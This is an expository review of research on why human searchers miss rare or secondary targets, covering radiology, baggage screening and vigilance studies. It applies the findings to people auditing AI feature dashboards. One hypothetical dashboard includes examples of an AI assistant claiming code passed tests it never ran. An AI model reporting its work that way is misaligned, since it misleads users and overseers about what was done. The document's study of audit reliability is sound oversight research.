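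In the clinic, the radiologists' cutoff of about 0.2 matches an M of roughly 80 if the prevalence was 1%, so they were already treating a missed cancer as far worse than an unnecessary recall. But their laboratory cutoff matches an M of less than 2. Someone who kept M at 80 in both settings would have reported nearly every mammogram in the laboratory. Either the radiologists thought about costs differently when there were no patients, or they adjusted to prevalence much less than the formula requires. So their 30% miss rate doesn't prove that they overreacted to rarity.

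The people looking for tools erred in the other direction. Because their d′ was so high, a c of only about 1.0 would have maximized accuracy at 2% prevalence. Their actual c was 1.4, even though the instructions asked them to treat tools as dangerous items in airport baggage.

People don't seem to compute anything like this formula. In *The influence of visibility and prevalence rate on visual search*, Manavalan, Lee and Vilares (2026) hid some or all of a display and told participants after each answer whether it was right. Targets were present in 50% or 25% of the displays. When everything was hidden, participants learned to answer "present" about as often as targets occurred. At 25% prevalence, that strategy is right 62.5% of the time, whereas always answering "absent" is right 75% of the time. When part of the display was visible, participants rarely answered "present" if the target was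 in the hidden part. The researchers concluded that people use both prevalence and what they see, but mix several strategies.

### Two thresholds and their rivals

Researchers calculate the criterion c from a person's answers, so it doesn't show whether a searcher who missed a target looked straight at it and rejected it or never looked at it.

Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in *Varying Target Prevalence Reveals Two Dissociable Decision Criteria* (2010) that when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before accepting an object as a target and also give up sooner. In their account, a searcher inspects the objects in a display one after another and accepts one as a target if there is enough evidence for it. A separate quitting threshold sets how long the searcher continues before deciding that no target is there.

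A searcher finds a target only by both looking at it and accepting it:

hit rate = chance of looking at the target × chance of accepting it once seen

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people look at 90% of common targets and correctly identify 95% of those they look at. They miss 14.5%. If those figures fall to 70% and 85% for rare targets, they miss 40.5%, and in about three-quarters of those misses they never looked at the target. Peltier and Becker tracked people's eyes and found a similar share. At a prevalence of 10%, searchers had never inspected the target in 76% of misses (recounted in Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*). *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of baggage screening, also reports that searchers look at fewer objects as prevalence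 falls.

Quitting early also gives a searcher fewer chances to mistake a harmless object for a target, so it lowers both hits and false alarms. This can raise the calculated c even if the searcher requires no more evidence than before to call an object a target. A criterion shift in published data could therefore come from a change in either the threshold for quitting or the threshold for calling an object a target.

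#### Slips of the response key

Fleck and Mitroff had a simpler explanation. A person who has answered "absent" fifty times in a row may see a hammer but press that key again before they can stop themselves. The researchers tested this by letting ten participants press another key to reverse their previous answer. Before corrections, this group missed 8%, 19% and 27% of the tools at 50%, 10% and 2% prevalence, much like the group without the option. After corrections, they missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the effect of prevalence was no longer statistically significant. Over 94% of the corrections reversed a miss.

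The timing of the answers also fits this explanation. In the group that could not correct their answers, answers leading up to a miss were 231 milliseconds faster than answers leading up to a hit. People slowed down after a miss even though nobody had told them they had made a mistake, so apparently some of them knew.

Slips explain some misses in fast tasks, but the claim that rarity is otherwise harmless is too strong. Even after corrections, the miss rate at 2% prevalence was more than twice the rate at 50%, and ten people who each saw 20 rare targets are too few to rule out a real difference of that size. Two years later, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe stated their result in their paper's title, *Even in Correctable Search, Some Types of Rare Targets Are Frequently Missed*. Slips are also unlikely to explain the misses in mammograms. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists typically spend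 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, whereas their participants took less than 3 seconds per display. They took this as a reason to doubt that prevalence mattered in radiology. The experiment in the breast clinic, six years later, suggests that it does matter, for reasons other than fast keypresses.

#### Objects that never attract a look

Other explanations concern what attracts searchers' attention. Searchers look first at objects that share features with the target, such as a handle when the target is a tool. Psychologists call this guidance. If people keep a rare target less firmly in mind, its features may attract their attention less. Mitroff similarly suggested that players of the phone game gave low priority to items that hardly ever appeared.

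According to a similar explanation, the activation-threshold account, the searcher inspects only objects whose activation is high enough. Activation measures how strongly an object resembles the target at a glance. A long run of displays without targets raises the threshold, so the searcher inspects fewer objects, ends the search quickly, and misses targets that don't stand out.

To separate this from quitting, Becker and colleagues removed the opportunity to quit. In one version of their task, 24 letter-like shapes drifted across the screen for 24 minutes, with new ones entering as old ones left. Participants pressed a key when they saw the target letter and had no key for "absent". In the static version, each display stayed up for six seconds whatever the participant did. The target was present in 10% or 40% of the six-second periods. Across 193 participants, the effect of prevalence was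 about as large for the drifting shapes as for the static ones. It should have been much smaller for the drifting shapes if early quitting causes about three-quarters of the misses.

In a second experiment, people searched for two letters at once, one of which appeared four times as often as the other. They missed the rarer letter more often in both static and drifting displays. Giving up early would not by itself explain this difference, because it should make people miss both letters equally often.

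These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that quitting is the main cause, but they don't establish that the activation threshold is. Participants worked online and the researchers recorded key presses, so the data would look the same if searchers had looked at the rare letter but demanded more evidence before accepting it. Quitting can still matter in tasks where people are free to move on, which includes nearly all screening work.

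#### Wandering minds

The newest competing explanation is mind wandering. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, June 2026), 60 people each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls, with targets in either 10% or 50% of them. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered. Statistical models that ignored mind wandering fitted the results far worse than models that included it. In most of their analyses, the researchers attributed more than half of the low-prevalence effect to mind wandering.

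The data show convincingly that distracted people miss targets, but much less convincingly that rarity distracted them. For displays that contained a target, the best-scoring model left out prevalence altogether, including any influence it might have on mind wandering. The timing doesn't fit well either. People whose minds had wandered took longer to answer "absent", whereas people searching for rare targets answered "absent" faster. Mind wandering might add to the effect of rarity, but it can't explain these faster answers.

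No single one of these explanations probably covers every task from tapping a phone to reading mammograms. In practice, it matters most whether the searcher looked at the target. Someone who never looked at it needs a reason to keep searching, while someone who looked and rejected it needs better evidence or a lower cutoff.

### What the experiments show together

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, July 2026), the largest synthesis so far, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a low prevalence (1% to 30%) with a medium one (40% to 60%). The paper reports each change as Hedges' g, which is the medium-prevalence average minus the low-prevalence average, divided by the standard deviation. A negative g for the criterion therefore means that people were more cautious about reporting a target when targets were rare.

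| | Average g | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion | −1.80 | −2.14 to −1.46 | −3.50 to −0.10 |
| Sensitivity | 0.13 | −0.11 to 0.37 | −0.66 to 0.92 |

The confidence interval shows the uncertainty about the average, and the prediction interval shows where a new study's result would probably fall. A criterion shift of −1.80 is very large for psychology, and new studies should nearly always find a shift in the same direction. Sensitivity did not change reliably, although particular tasks may well show a gain or a loss. Horowitz (2017) reached the same basic conclusion in an earlier meta-analysis of 37 comparisons from 13 publications.

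Caruso and colleagues then looked at what affects the size of the shift. They found no reliable difference between professionals and novices, between medical images and simulated baggage, or between timed and untimed searches. The shift grew with the gap in prevalence, by about 0.05 per percentage point. It was also 0.97 larger in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they were right. Summaries at the end of a block had no such effect, but all six estimates for summaries came from a single publication.

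The feedback result is weaker than it sounds. Its confidence interval is wide, from 0.08 to 1.86, and it was one of two significant results among 24 regressions, when chance alone would produce about one. Studies with and without feedback also differ in other ways, so experiments that switch feedback on and off for the same task are better evidence.

The average may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when small studies with unimpressive results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think it more likely that the effect really differs between studies. They included only published, peer-reviewed work, so their data can't show which explanation is right. They also had to leave out more than half of roughly 140 eligible comparisons for lack of data. Unpublished results would have to be very different to eliminate a shift this large, but they could make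 it noticeably smaller.

The range of prevalences is a more serious limitation for an auditor. Most of the low-prevalence conditions were between 2% and 5%, and few were below 1%. The invented review queue had a prevalence of 0.9%, or 0.14% with a leakier filter. The evidence below 1% comes mostly from the breast clinic and the phone game.

### When rarity makes people report more

Sometimes the cutoff moves the other way, and people accept milder examples as clear ones become rare. Levari and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people one dot at a time, in colors ranging from purple to blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. At first, half of the dots came from the blue side of the range. As that share fell to 6%, people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. The same thing happened when people judged whether faces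 were threatening and whether proposals for scientific experiments were unethical.

Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference to feedback. They repeated the dot task online, lowering the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% without telling participants. Each person did the task both with and without feedback after every answer. In the data from 51 people, participants called fewer dots blue as blue became rarer when they had feedback, and more when they had none. Sensitivity hardly changed in either case.

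An example with invented numbers shows why feedback might matter. Suppose a person is wrong about 20% of blue dots and 20% of purple ones.

| In 100 dots | 50 blue | 10 blue |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 10 | 18 |
| "Blue" answers | 50 | 26 |

With feedback, this person learns that nine out of ten errors are now false alarms and becomes more reluctant to answer "blue". Without feedback, the person notices only that they are answering "blue" less often. There may be fewer blue dots, or the person may be overlooking some, and the natural way to correct for overlooking them is to accept weaker evidence.

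Lyu and colleagues found a similar pattern with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, except among people who had first done the task with feedback. Those people stayed cautious after the feedback stopped and did not widen their category. Habits from one batch of items can evidently carry over into the next.

In searches, as opposed to judgments of single items, removing feedback more often cancels the low-prevalence effect than reverses it. Caruso and colleagues describe this in two tasks, watching for road hazards and identifying blast cells (immature cells in blood samples). In both, people became more cautious about reporting targets as targets became rarer, but only if they received feedback. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people searched for a T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. The 106 participants who received feedback missed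 more targets when targets were rarer. The 98 who received none missed about as many at either prevalence, but raised more false alarms when targets were rarer.

But feedback can't be the whole explanation. Dewis and colleagues also had people search for a T among Ls without feedback, and their participants missed more of the rare targets. Their rare targets were rarer than Cox's, at 10% instead of 20%, which may or may not explain the different result. Fleck and Mitroff didn't give feedback either, but they announced the prevalence beforehand. Radiologists rarely find out quickly whether they have missed something, yet they know from years of practice that cancer is rare. The effect may depend on whether people are confident that targets are rare, however they learned it.

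People seem most likely to widen a category when it has no sharp edge and nobody corrects their judgments. "Dangerous feature" is such a category, closer to "unethical proposal" than to "hammer", and an auditor seldom learns whether a feature that looked harmless was in fact dangerous. But auditors generally expect dangerous features to be rare, which makes them more reluctant to flag one. Both pressures could affect the same auditor in turn, if they train on examples with answers and then work for weeks without any. A steady number of flags would not show that the auditor's standard had stayed the same, because a widening idea of danger can offset a fall in the number of dangerous features.

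## What is missed when there is more than one kind of danger to find?

Most experiments on rare targets put at most one target in each display. But a scan can contain two tumors, and a feature dashboard can show two patterns that an auditor should report. Radiologists noticed in the 1960s that they were more likely to overlook an abnormality if they had already found another in the same image. They call this satisfaction of search. Psychologists later found the same effect in volunteers looking for letters, and prefer the name "subsequent search miss" because it doesn't imply a cause.

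### Adding a nodule to a chest X-ray

Tuddenham suggested in 1962 that a radiologist who finds one abnormality becomes satisfied with the meaning of the image and stops looking. Nobody tested this for about thirty years, according to a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*. Ordinary X-rays are poorly suited to testing it, because images with two abnormalities also differ in many other ways from images with one.

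Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1990), in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology*, got around this by making two versions of the same X-ray. They took images that already contained an abnormality and added a simulated nodule, a small round spot that can indicate lung cancer, elsewhere in the image. The original abnormality was identical in both versions, and the researchers scored only the answers about it. Radiologists detected it less accurately when the nodule was there, as measured by the area under the ROC curve. In a 2007 experiment of the same type, the area fell from 0.68 to 0.65.

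In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015* (Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015), 20 radiologists read 64 digital chest X-rays with and without an added nodule. Half of the images contained other abnormalities, such as rib fractures, hernias or tuberculosis. The nodule no longer affected how accurately the radiologists detected these abnormalities, but it made them more reluctant to report them. At the midpoint between the radiologists' strictest and most lenient cutoffs, adding the nodule lowered the hit rate from 35% to 29% and the false-alarm rate from 11.5% to 7.5%. From these rates, sensitivity (d′) works out to 0.8 without the nodule and 0.9 with it, and the criterion (c) rises from 0.8 to 1.0.

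The researchers then reanalyzed their older experiments and found the same reluctance, along with a real loss of accuracy. They don't know why the loss of accuracy has since disappeared, though they suspect changes in how radiologists train and work. A missed fracture is just as bad for the patient either way, but the two causes need different remedies.

### How large is the effect?

Caruso and colleagues pooled estimates of the low-prevalence effect, but there seems to be no similar meta-analysis for this one. The best recent figures come from *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, August 2026). Participants searched for "ghosts in the forest", semi-transparent faces blended into photographs of dense woodland. Each scene had up to two faces, one conspicuous and one faint. As in the X-ray experiments, versions of the same scene differed only in which faces were present.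 Sixty adults without medical training did the task online, and 18 radiologists did a shorter version at a congress in Vienna.

| Faces found | 60 adults | 18 radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous face, alone | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| Conspicuous face, with a faint one | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| Faint face, alone | 58.3% | 68.5% |
| Faint face, with a conspicuous one | 48.1% | 50.0% |

When a conspicuous face was also present, the untrained group found the faint one about 10 percentage points less often, and the radiologists about 18. Expertise in reading scans did not appear to reduce this effect, but each radiologist saw only six scenes of each experimental type, so the difference between the groups may be chance.

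Many earlier experiments exaggerated the effect because of how they calculated it. Researchers wanted to know how often people found the faint target after finding the conspicuous one, so they left out displays in which people found the faint target first, which tend to be those where it is easy to find. *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses* (Becker, Anderson and Brascamp, 2020) showed that leaving them out can produce an apparent effect where none exists.

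To see how, suppose that finding one face has no influence on finding the other. Let p be the share of faint faces that people find, and s the share of double finds in which the conspicuous face came first. Among displays where people found the conspicuous face, a share ps has the faint face found second, a share 1 − p has it missed, and the remaining p(1 − s), where it was found first, drops out. The expected hit rate for the faint face is therefore

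ps / (ps + 1 − p)

In the untrained group, p was 0.583 and s was about 0.88, which gives roughly 55%, but Hollingworth and colleagues observed 46%. So about 3 points of the 12-point drop from 58% came from the calculation, and the other 9 were real.

When Becker and colleagues applied their correction to two of their own data sets with modest effects, neither effect remained significant, but a larger effect in other researchers' data did. Adamo and colleagues list four ways to calculate the effect from that last data set, with results ranging from 0.93 to 1.63 standard deviations. Averaging published results without recalculating them would mix these methods.

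### Why a first find can hide a second

Searchers might miss the second target because they stop too early, because they start looking for more targets like the first, or because the first target is still taking up their attention and memory. Each explanation has some experimental support, but none accounts for all the misses.

#### Stopping early

Early evidence went against Tuddenham's idea. Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991), in *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, timed ten readers of chest X-rays. In a typical 46-second inspection, the readers found the added nodule at 18 seconds and the original abnormality at 25. They spent the same total time on an image whether it had two abnormalities, one or none.

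Total time can be misleading, however, because it includes the time spent examining and reporting the first find. If that takes several seconds and the total doesn't change, less time is left for searching. In a later study of CT scans, which show the body as a stack of thin slices, readers spent 9 seconds longer on a range of slices when it contained an added nodule, and 12 seconds less on the rest of the scan.

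Hollingworth and colleagues designed the ghost experiment to separate the two. They subtracted the time people spent answering questions about a face they had found. When people missed a lone faint face, they searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up. When they found the conspicuous face but missed the faint one, they searched for only 12.8 seconds in total. People who searched longer after finding a conspicuous face also lost less accuracy on the faint ones, although the correlation was modest (−0.32). The researchers did not control when people stopped, so the correlation could partly reflect other differences between people, such as conscientiousness.

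Stopping early in this task was also fairly sensible. Each untrained participant saw 36 scenes with a conspicuous face, and 12 of these also had a faint one. They saw another 24 scenes without a conspicuous face, and 12 of these had a faint one. A faint face was therefore less likely in scenes with a conspicuous face (one in three) than in scenes without one (one in two). Nobody told the participants this, but they may have sensed it. In an experiment by Stothart and Brockmole, which Adamo and colleagues describe, people who expected a second target searched longer after finding the first.

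Stopping early can't explain misses in which the searcher looked at the target. In *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1998) tracked the eyes of 20 radiologists. The radiologists looked for 7.8 seconds at the abnormalities they missed when a nodule was present, and for 7.5 seconds when it was not. Searchers never look at about half of the second targets they miss in simple displays of letters, but in X-rays they usually look at the ones they miss and fail to recognize or report them.

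#### Looking for more of the same

A person who finds a pistol in a bag may become more likely to notice other pistols and less likely to notice a bottle of liquid explosive. Biggs and colleagues tested this with simulated baggage and nearly 100 kinds of target. According to Adamo and colleagues, people missed fewer second targets when the second shared the first's color or category, such as a gun and bullets, and missed the fewest when the two were identical. *The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors* reports a similar result for shapes on a screen, mainly in shorter searches.

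People still missed second targets that were identical to the first, so similarity is only part of the explanation. But it matters to anyone looking for several kinds of danger, because the second will often be unlike the first.

#### A mind still busy with the first find

Cain and Mitroff tested the remaining explanation by making the first target disappear as soon as someone found it. People then missed fewer second targets. The researchers interpreted this to mean that a found target takes up working memory, the small store of what a person is currently thinking about, and that removing the target frees some of that memory.

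In a follow-up, Cain and colleagues ended the search once people found the first target, then showed the same display a little later with that target removed. People now found the remaining target as often as if it had been the only one from the start. This is encouraging, but it doesn't single out memory as the cause, because showing the display again without the first target also removes the reason to stop early and the example that primes people to look for more of the same.

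People are especially likely to miss a second target if their eyes land on it within about 200 to 500 milliseconds of landing on the first. Psychologists already knew of this brief lapse, called the attentional blink, from experiments that show items in rapid succession. The lapse probably matters little to someone who reads text for minutes at a time.

### Dangers nobody asked for

All of these searchers knew a second target was possible. People are much worse at noticing things they aren't looking for, a failure called inattentional blindness.

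In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't notice it, though eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

Radiologists can miss medically important findings, not just a gorilla with no medical meaning. In *The invisible breast cancer*, Williams and colleagues (2021) gave 50 radiologists the same task of finding lung nodules. The last scan also contained a breast tumor 9.1 centimeters across and enlarged lymph nodes. Sixty-six percent of the radiologists missed the tumor and 30% missed the lymph nodes. Neither experience nor skill at finding nodules predicted who would miss them.

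The researchers then asked another 30 radiologists to look for a broader range of abnormalities. Only 3% missed the tumor and 10% missed the lymph nodes. The radiologists in the first group were therefore able to recognize a breast tumor, but the narrow instruction led two-thirds of them to overlook it. The narrow instruction made a much larger difference than the conspicuous first target did in the ghost experiment. It is also easier to fix, at least when the person writing the instructions can think of the danger in advance.

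People may take in more than they report. *I'll ask you again* (Ernst and Wolfe, 2026) mentions an experiment by Nartker and colleagues in which people who denied seeing an unexpected object still answered questions about it better than chance. But an auditor's report would contain only what the auditor was aware of.

### What it costs to look for everything

The broader instruction helped people find the breast tumor. Telling auditors to look for anything dangerous has drawbacks, though, because they would have to search for many things at once.

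Searching for many specific objects at once takes surprisingly little extra time. In *Saved by a Log*, Wolfe (2012) had people memorize up to 100 pictured objects and then search displays for any of them. Search time rose with the logarithm of the number of objects memorized, so going from 8 to 16 added about as much time as going from 16 to 32.

Dangers in an AI model are categories, which are harder to find than specific items. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, in *Errors in visual search*, describe a 2017 experiment in which half of the targets were specific pictures, such as one particular butterfly, and the other half were categories, such as any piece of furniture. People missed the categories more often. The experiment was meant to model radiologists who search for pneumonia and overlook signs of lung cancer. The analogy is uncertain, because Rubtsova and Gorbunova, in *Incidental Findings in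 Relation to Subsequent Search Misses in Visual Search*, looked for both this kind of error and the usual misses of second targets in one laboratory task, and found only the missed second targets.

Searching for even two categories of target can reduce accuracy. In *Costs in searching for two targets* (2007), Menneer and colleagues had people search X-ray images for metal weapons and explosive devices. Participants were less accurate when they looked for both at once than when they looked for each separately. The researchers suggested dividing the work between screeners.

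Part of this cost would remain even for a reviewer with perfect memory and attention. Each additional category is another way for a harmless item to look suspicious by chance. If a reviewer checks k independent categories and has a false-alarm rate of f for each, the share of harmless items that they flag is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

With one category and an f of 10%, the reviewer flags 10% of harmless items. With ten categories, it is 65%, which is far too many to follow up. To get back to 10%, the reviewer has to reduce f to about 1% per category by demanding more evidence. If d′ is 2, this cuts the hit rate from 76% to 38%:

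| Categories | False alarms per category | Harmless items flagged | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 76% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% | 76% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 38% |

The hit rate here counts only targets flagged under the right category. Including those flagged under a wrong category would raise the last figure to about 43%. Real categories overlap, so the real drop in hit rate should be somewhat smaller. Someone who suspects manipulation, for example, will probably suspect deception on the same evidence.

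This doesn't make a narrow search safer, because a reviewer who looks for only one of ten dangers may find it 76% of the time but will find few of the other nine, just as the radiologists looking for nodules mostly missed the tumor. Separate passes for different dangers would avoid some of the loss but take more of the reviewer's time, and false alarms would still add up across passes.

### A dashboard with two patterns

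None of these experiments used feature dashboards, so applying their results to an audit is an inference. A hypothetical dashboard shows twenty example passages for one feature, starting with those where the feature is most active. The first twelve are advertisements that exaggerate what a product can do, and the automated label is "Exaggerated marketing claims". In the last eight, an AI assistant tells a user that its code passed tests, though the assistant never ran them.

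The reader may well stop early, after six or seven advertisements, because they all suggest the same meaning and match the label. Stopping early is more likely because the reader has little reason to expect a second meaning. A radiologist knows that a patient can have two diseases, but an SAE is supposed to give each concept its own feature. Yet some features do have weaker examples that differ from the strongest ones, such as the bias features that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet.

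A reader who continues to the end may still interpret the last passages in light of the first, and see "All tests pass" as one more exaggerated claim about a product. Memory is probably the smallest problem, since the reader can write down the first pattern and reread the passages.

An accurate label might not help an auditor find a second kind of danger. In the 2007 experiment with added nodules, Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues' *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, computer prompts always pointed to the nodule and never to anything else. The radiologists reported more nodules than readers in an earlier experiment had without prompts, but the nodule still made them less accurate on the other abnormalities. A label based on a feature's strongest examples is similar to such a prompt, because it points the auditor to the main pattern, which the auditor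 would probably have found anyway.

The harm depends on what happens to the dashboard afterward. If the reader finds the advertisements mildly worrying and flags the feature, somebody may study it properly and discover the false test reports, but nobody will look at it again if the reader decides that it is about marketing and harmless. This second outcome is not strictly satisfaction of search, because the reader never found a first target, but it is worse. Hollingworth and colleagues make a similar point about cancer, where the most serious case is a harmless spot that distracts the radiologist from a malignant one.

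An auditor could also stop a whole audit too early. In the invented review queue, 90 of the 10,089 features are dangerous. If the queue were in random order, an auditor able to recognize 72 of the 90 would reach the first of those after about 138 dashboards on average. An auditor who stopped there to write up a striking discovery would have read 1.4% of the queue and left 89 dangerous features unreported.

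The X-ray experiments measure how one find affects the search of the rest of the same image, so they offer little evidence about how it affects the reading of the next dashboards. A find could even improve that reading, if it convinces the auditor that dangerous features are more common than they had thought. It should also be a reason to continue, because one dangerous feature in an AI model suggests that something went wrong in training, which makes others more likely, whereas in the ghost experiment a conspicuous face made a faint one less likely.

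## Do long sessions and tiredness cause misses?

Evidence is mixed on whether reviewers miss more targets when they tire from reading thousands of items, partly because "fatigue" can mean three different things. The vigilance decrement is the fall in detection over time on a monotonous watching task, and it can appear within half an hour. Tiredness after a working day builds up over many hours and several kinds of work. An item's place in a batch can also affect detection for reasons unrelated to tiredness, such as the reader getting used to the images or somebody having sorted the list.

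### Watching for a signal that soon disappears

In the Second World War, radar operators detected fewer submarines after about 30 minutes on watch, and fewer aircraft after about 45. Mackworth studied the problem by having Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and look for jumps of two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, and he recommended limiting such shifts to 30 minutes. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) recounts this history.

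Hundreds of studies followed, and See and colleagues published a meta-analysis of them in 1995. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) cites the meta-analysis as evidence that the decline is steeper when events come quickly, the task loads working memory heavily, or signals are hard to tell from their background.

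Mackworth's experiment shows that people struggle to keep their attention on a dull display, but it can't show what happens when they are free to look again. The clock hand's jump was over in a moment, so an observer whose mind wandered for two seconds could miss it entirely, whereas a radiologist can still examine the X-ray after the same lapse.

Almost all of this research took place in laboratories. By 2024, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could find only four studies of the vigilance decrement in people doing their real jobs. Two of these concerned radar. The wartime report found a decline but gave few details of its methods. A later study of 16 operators, which mixed simulated data into live air traffic, found no decline.

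### Longer sessions with medical images

Medical images resemble feature dashboards more than a clock does, because they stay in view and contain many things to examine. In 2014, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues reanalyzed six laboratory studies, combining two of them, to see how readers' answers changed over a session. The changes below are in percentage points, and asterisks mark the statistically significant ones.

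| Images | Cases per session | Change in hit rate | Change in false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 27 | +15* | −8* |
| Mammograms | 50 | −7 | −7 |
| Bone X-rays | 60 | −1 | −27* |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | −8* | −5 |
| Chest CT scans | 100 | −41* | −3 |

In the three longest sessions, readers became less willing to report an abnormality. Half of the images in those sessions were abnormal, so this was probably not because readers came to think disease was rare. Readers also sped up by 9% to 23% in every set with timing data.

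The 41-point fall for CT scans is very large. The scans in that study scrolled at a fixed speed, so readers could not slow down, which made the task more like Mackworth's clock than the tasks in the other studies were. But none of the six studies set out to measure the effect of time on task, and most used only a few case orders, so some of the later cases may have been harder.

### A million women's mammograms

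Two readers examine each mammogram in the English screening program. If both read a batch in the same order and become less alert toward the end, the last women's mammograms get two less alert readers. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested whether reversing the order for one reader would help.

The trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centers, in batches with a median size of 35. Software randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to view it in the same order or in opposite orders. They found cancer in 0.88% of women whose batches were read in opposite orders and 0.87% of women whose batches were read in the same order, a difference of 0.01 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.04). The two readers disagreed about equally often in both groups. At most centers the second reader could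 see the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the 16 centers that prevented this.

It is tempting to conclude that the readers did not tire, but the comparison was a weak test of that. Suppose that a reader's chance of missing a cancer rises steadily through a batch, from m − d/2 to m + d/2. Suppose also that the two readers' misses are independent, and that one report is enough for the cancer to be found. The average chance that both miss it is then

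same order: m² + d²/12

opposite order: m² − d²/12

Reversing one reader's order therefore finds an extra d²/6 of the cancers, where d is the rise in the miss rate over the batch. If misses triple from 10% to 30%, d is 0.2 and the extra share is 0.67%. About 1% of the women had cancer, so the detection rate would rise by less than 0.01 percentage points, far too small a gain to detect even in this trial. The researchers had planned for a gain of one cancer per 2,000 women, which on these assumptions would require the miss rate to rise by more than 50 percentage points within a single batch.

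The trial does show that reversing the order is not worth the effort. An additional analysis by case position is more informative about whether readers get worse. The first reader was about as likely to find a cancer in the 40th case as in the first case, but recalled fewer women for further tests by the 40th. However, forty cases take only 20 to 30 minutes, so a decline may not have had time to develop.

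#### Up to 200 women without a break

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) used the trial's records to follow readers for longer. They counted how many women's mammograms a reader had judged since their last break of at least 20 minutes, up to 200. Most readers took more than two hours to reach 200. The researchers also included cancers diagnosed within three years of screening, so they could count misses as well as hits.

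| Women since the last break | Recalled for further tests | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Readers became faster and raised fewer false alarms, and the researchers found no significant fall in cancer detection. They concluded that screening services should let readers choose how long their sessions last.

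The study is strong evidence against a steep decline in detection during a session, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. For every five additional women, the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 200 women, that factor applies about forty times, which multiplies the odds by 0.92 (0.998⁴⁰), with an interval of 0.79 to 1.03. The odds of finding a cancer at the end of a long session could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth lower than at the start to slightly higher.

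A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, described in the same paper, found a statistically significant decline over the first 100 cases, with 5% fewer cancers detected and 19% fewer false alarms. The English estimate for 100 cases is 0.998²⁰, or 0.96, a fall of about 4%. The two estimates of the effect are therefore similar, but only the Norwegian one was statistically significant.

Greater caution about reporting could by itself explain a loss of this size. Suppose one English reader finds 80% of cancers at the start of a session. Assuming bell curves of equal width and no change in d′, the fall in recalls from 4.66% to 3.24% means the criterion c rose by about 0.2. The hit rate would then drop to about 74%, a relative loss of 7%, which is well within the range consistent with the English data. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues also favor a shift in caution, combined with a lower quitting threshold,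 as an explanation over a loss of vigilance. They suggest that English readers miss few additional cancers as a result, because these readers recall women on such slight signs that the recalls they drop first are mostly false alarms.

These comparisons were not randomized, but the researchers checked the most obvious alternative explanations. Readers who went through a batch backward also sped up and recalled fewer women as they went, so differences between the women can't explain the trend. But readers chose when to stop. If they took breaks when they felt their concentration slipping, the data would contain few cases read in that state.

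Breaks partly reversed the trend. At the start of a session, readers recalled about 5% of women after at least eight hours away, and 4.7% when the count also included sessions after breaks as short as 20 minutes. A break seems to make readers more willing to report, which adds false alarms but might also help them catch some targets they would otherwise miss.

### Airport baggage and the 20-minute rule

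Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015), people who screen cabin baggage by X-ray at European airports "shall normally not spend more than 20 minutes continuously reviewing images" and must then stop reviewing for at least 10 minutes. The regulation remains in force, and the amendments of May 2025 (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/920*) and February 2026 (*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/449*) did not change this limit.

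*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) traces the limit to vigilance experiments like Mackworth's rather than to research on baggage, but its only source for this is a conversation with an airport security expert. Studies of screeners themselves give the limit partial support at best.

In a laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues (2007), professional screeners worked four one-hour blocks. After the first hour they had fewer hits, fewer false alarms and faster answers, which again suggests that they became more reluctant to report. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, found no drop in performance during an hour of simulated screening, whether or not screeners took a 10-minute break after every 20 minutes, though the breaks reduced their distress. In a similar experiment by Chavaillaz and colleagues, novices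 did equally well with fixed breaks of 5 or 10 minutes and with breaks they took whenever they liked.

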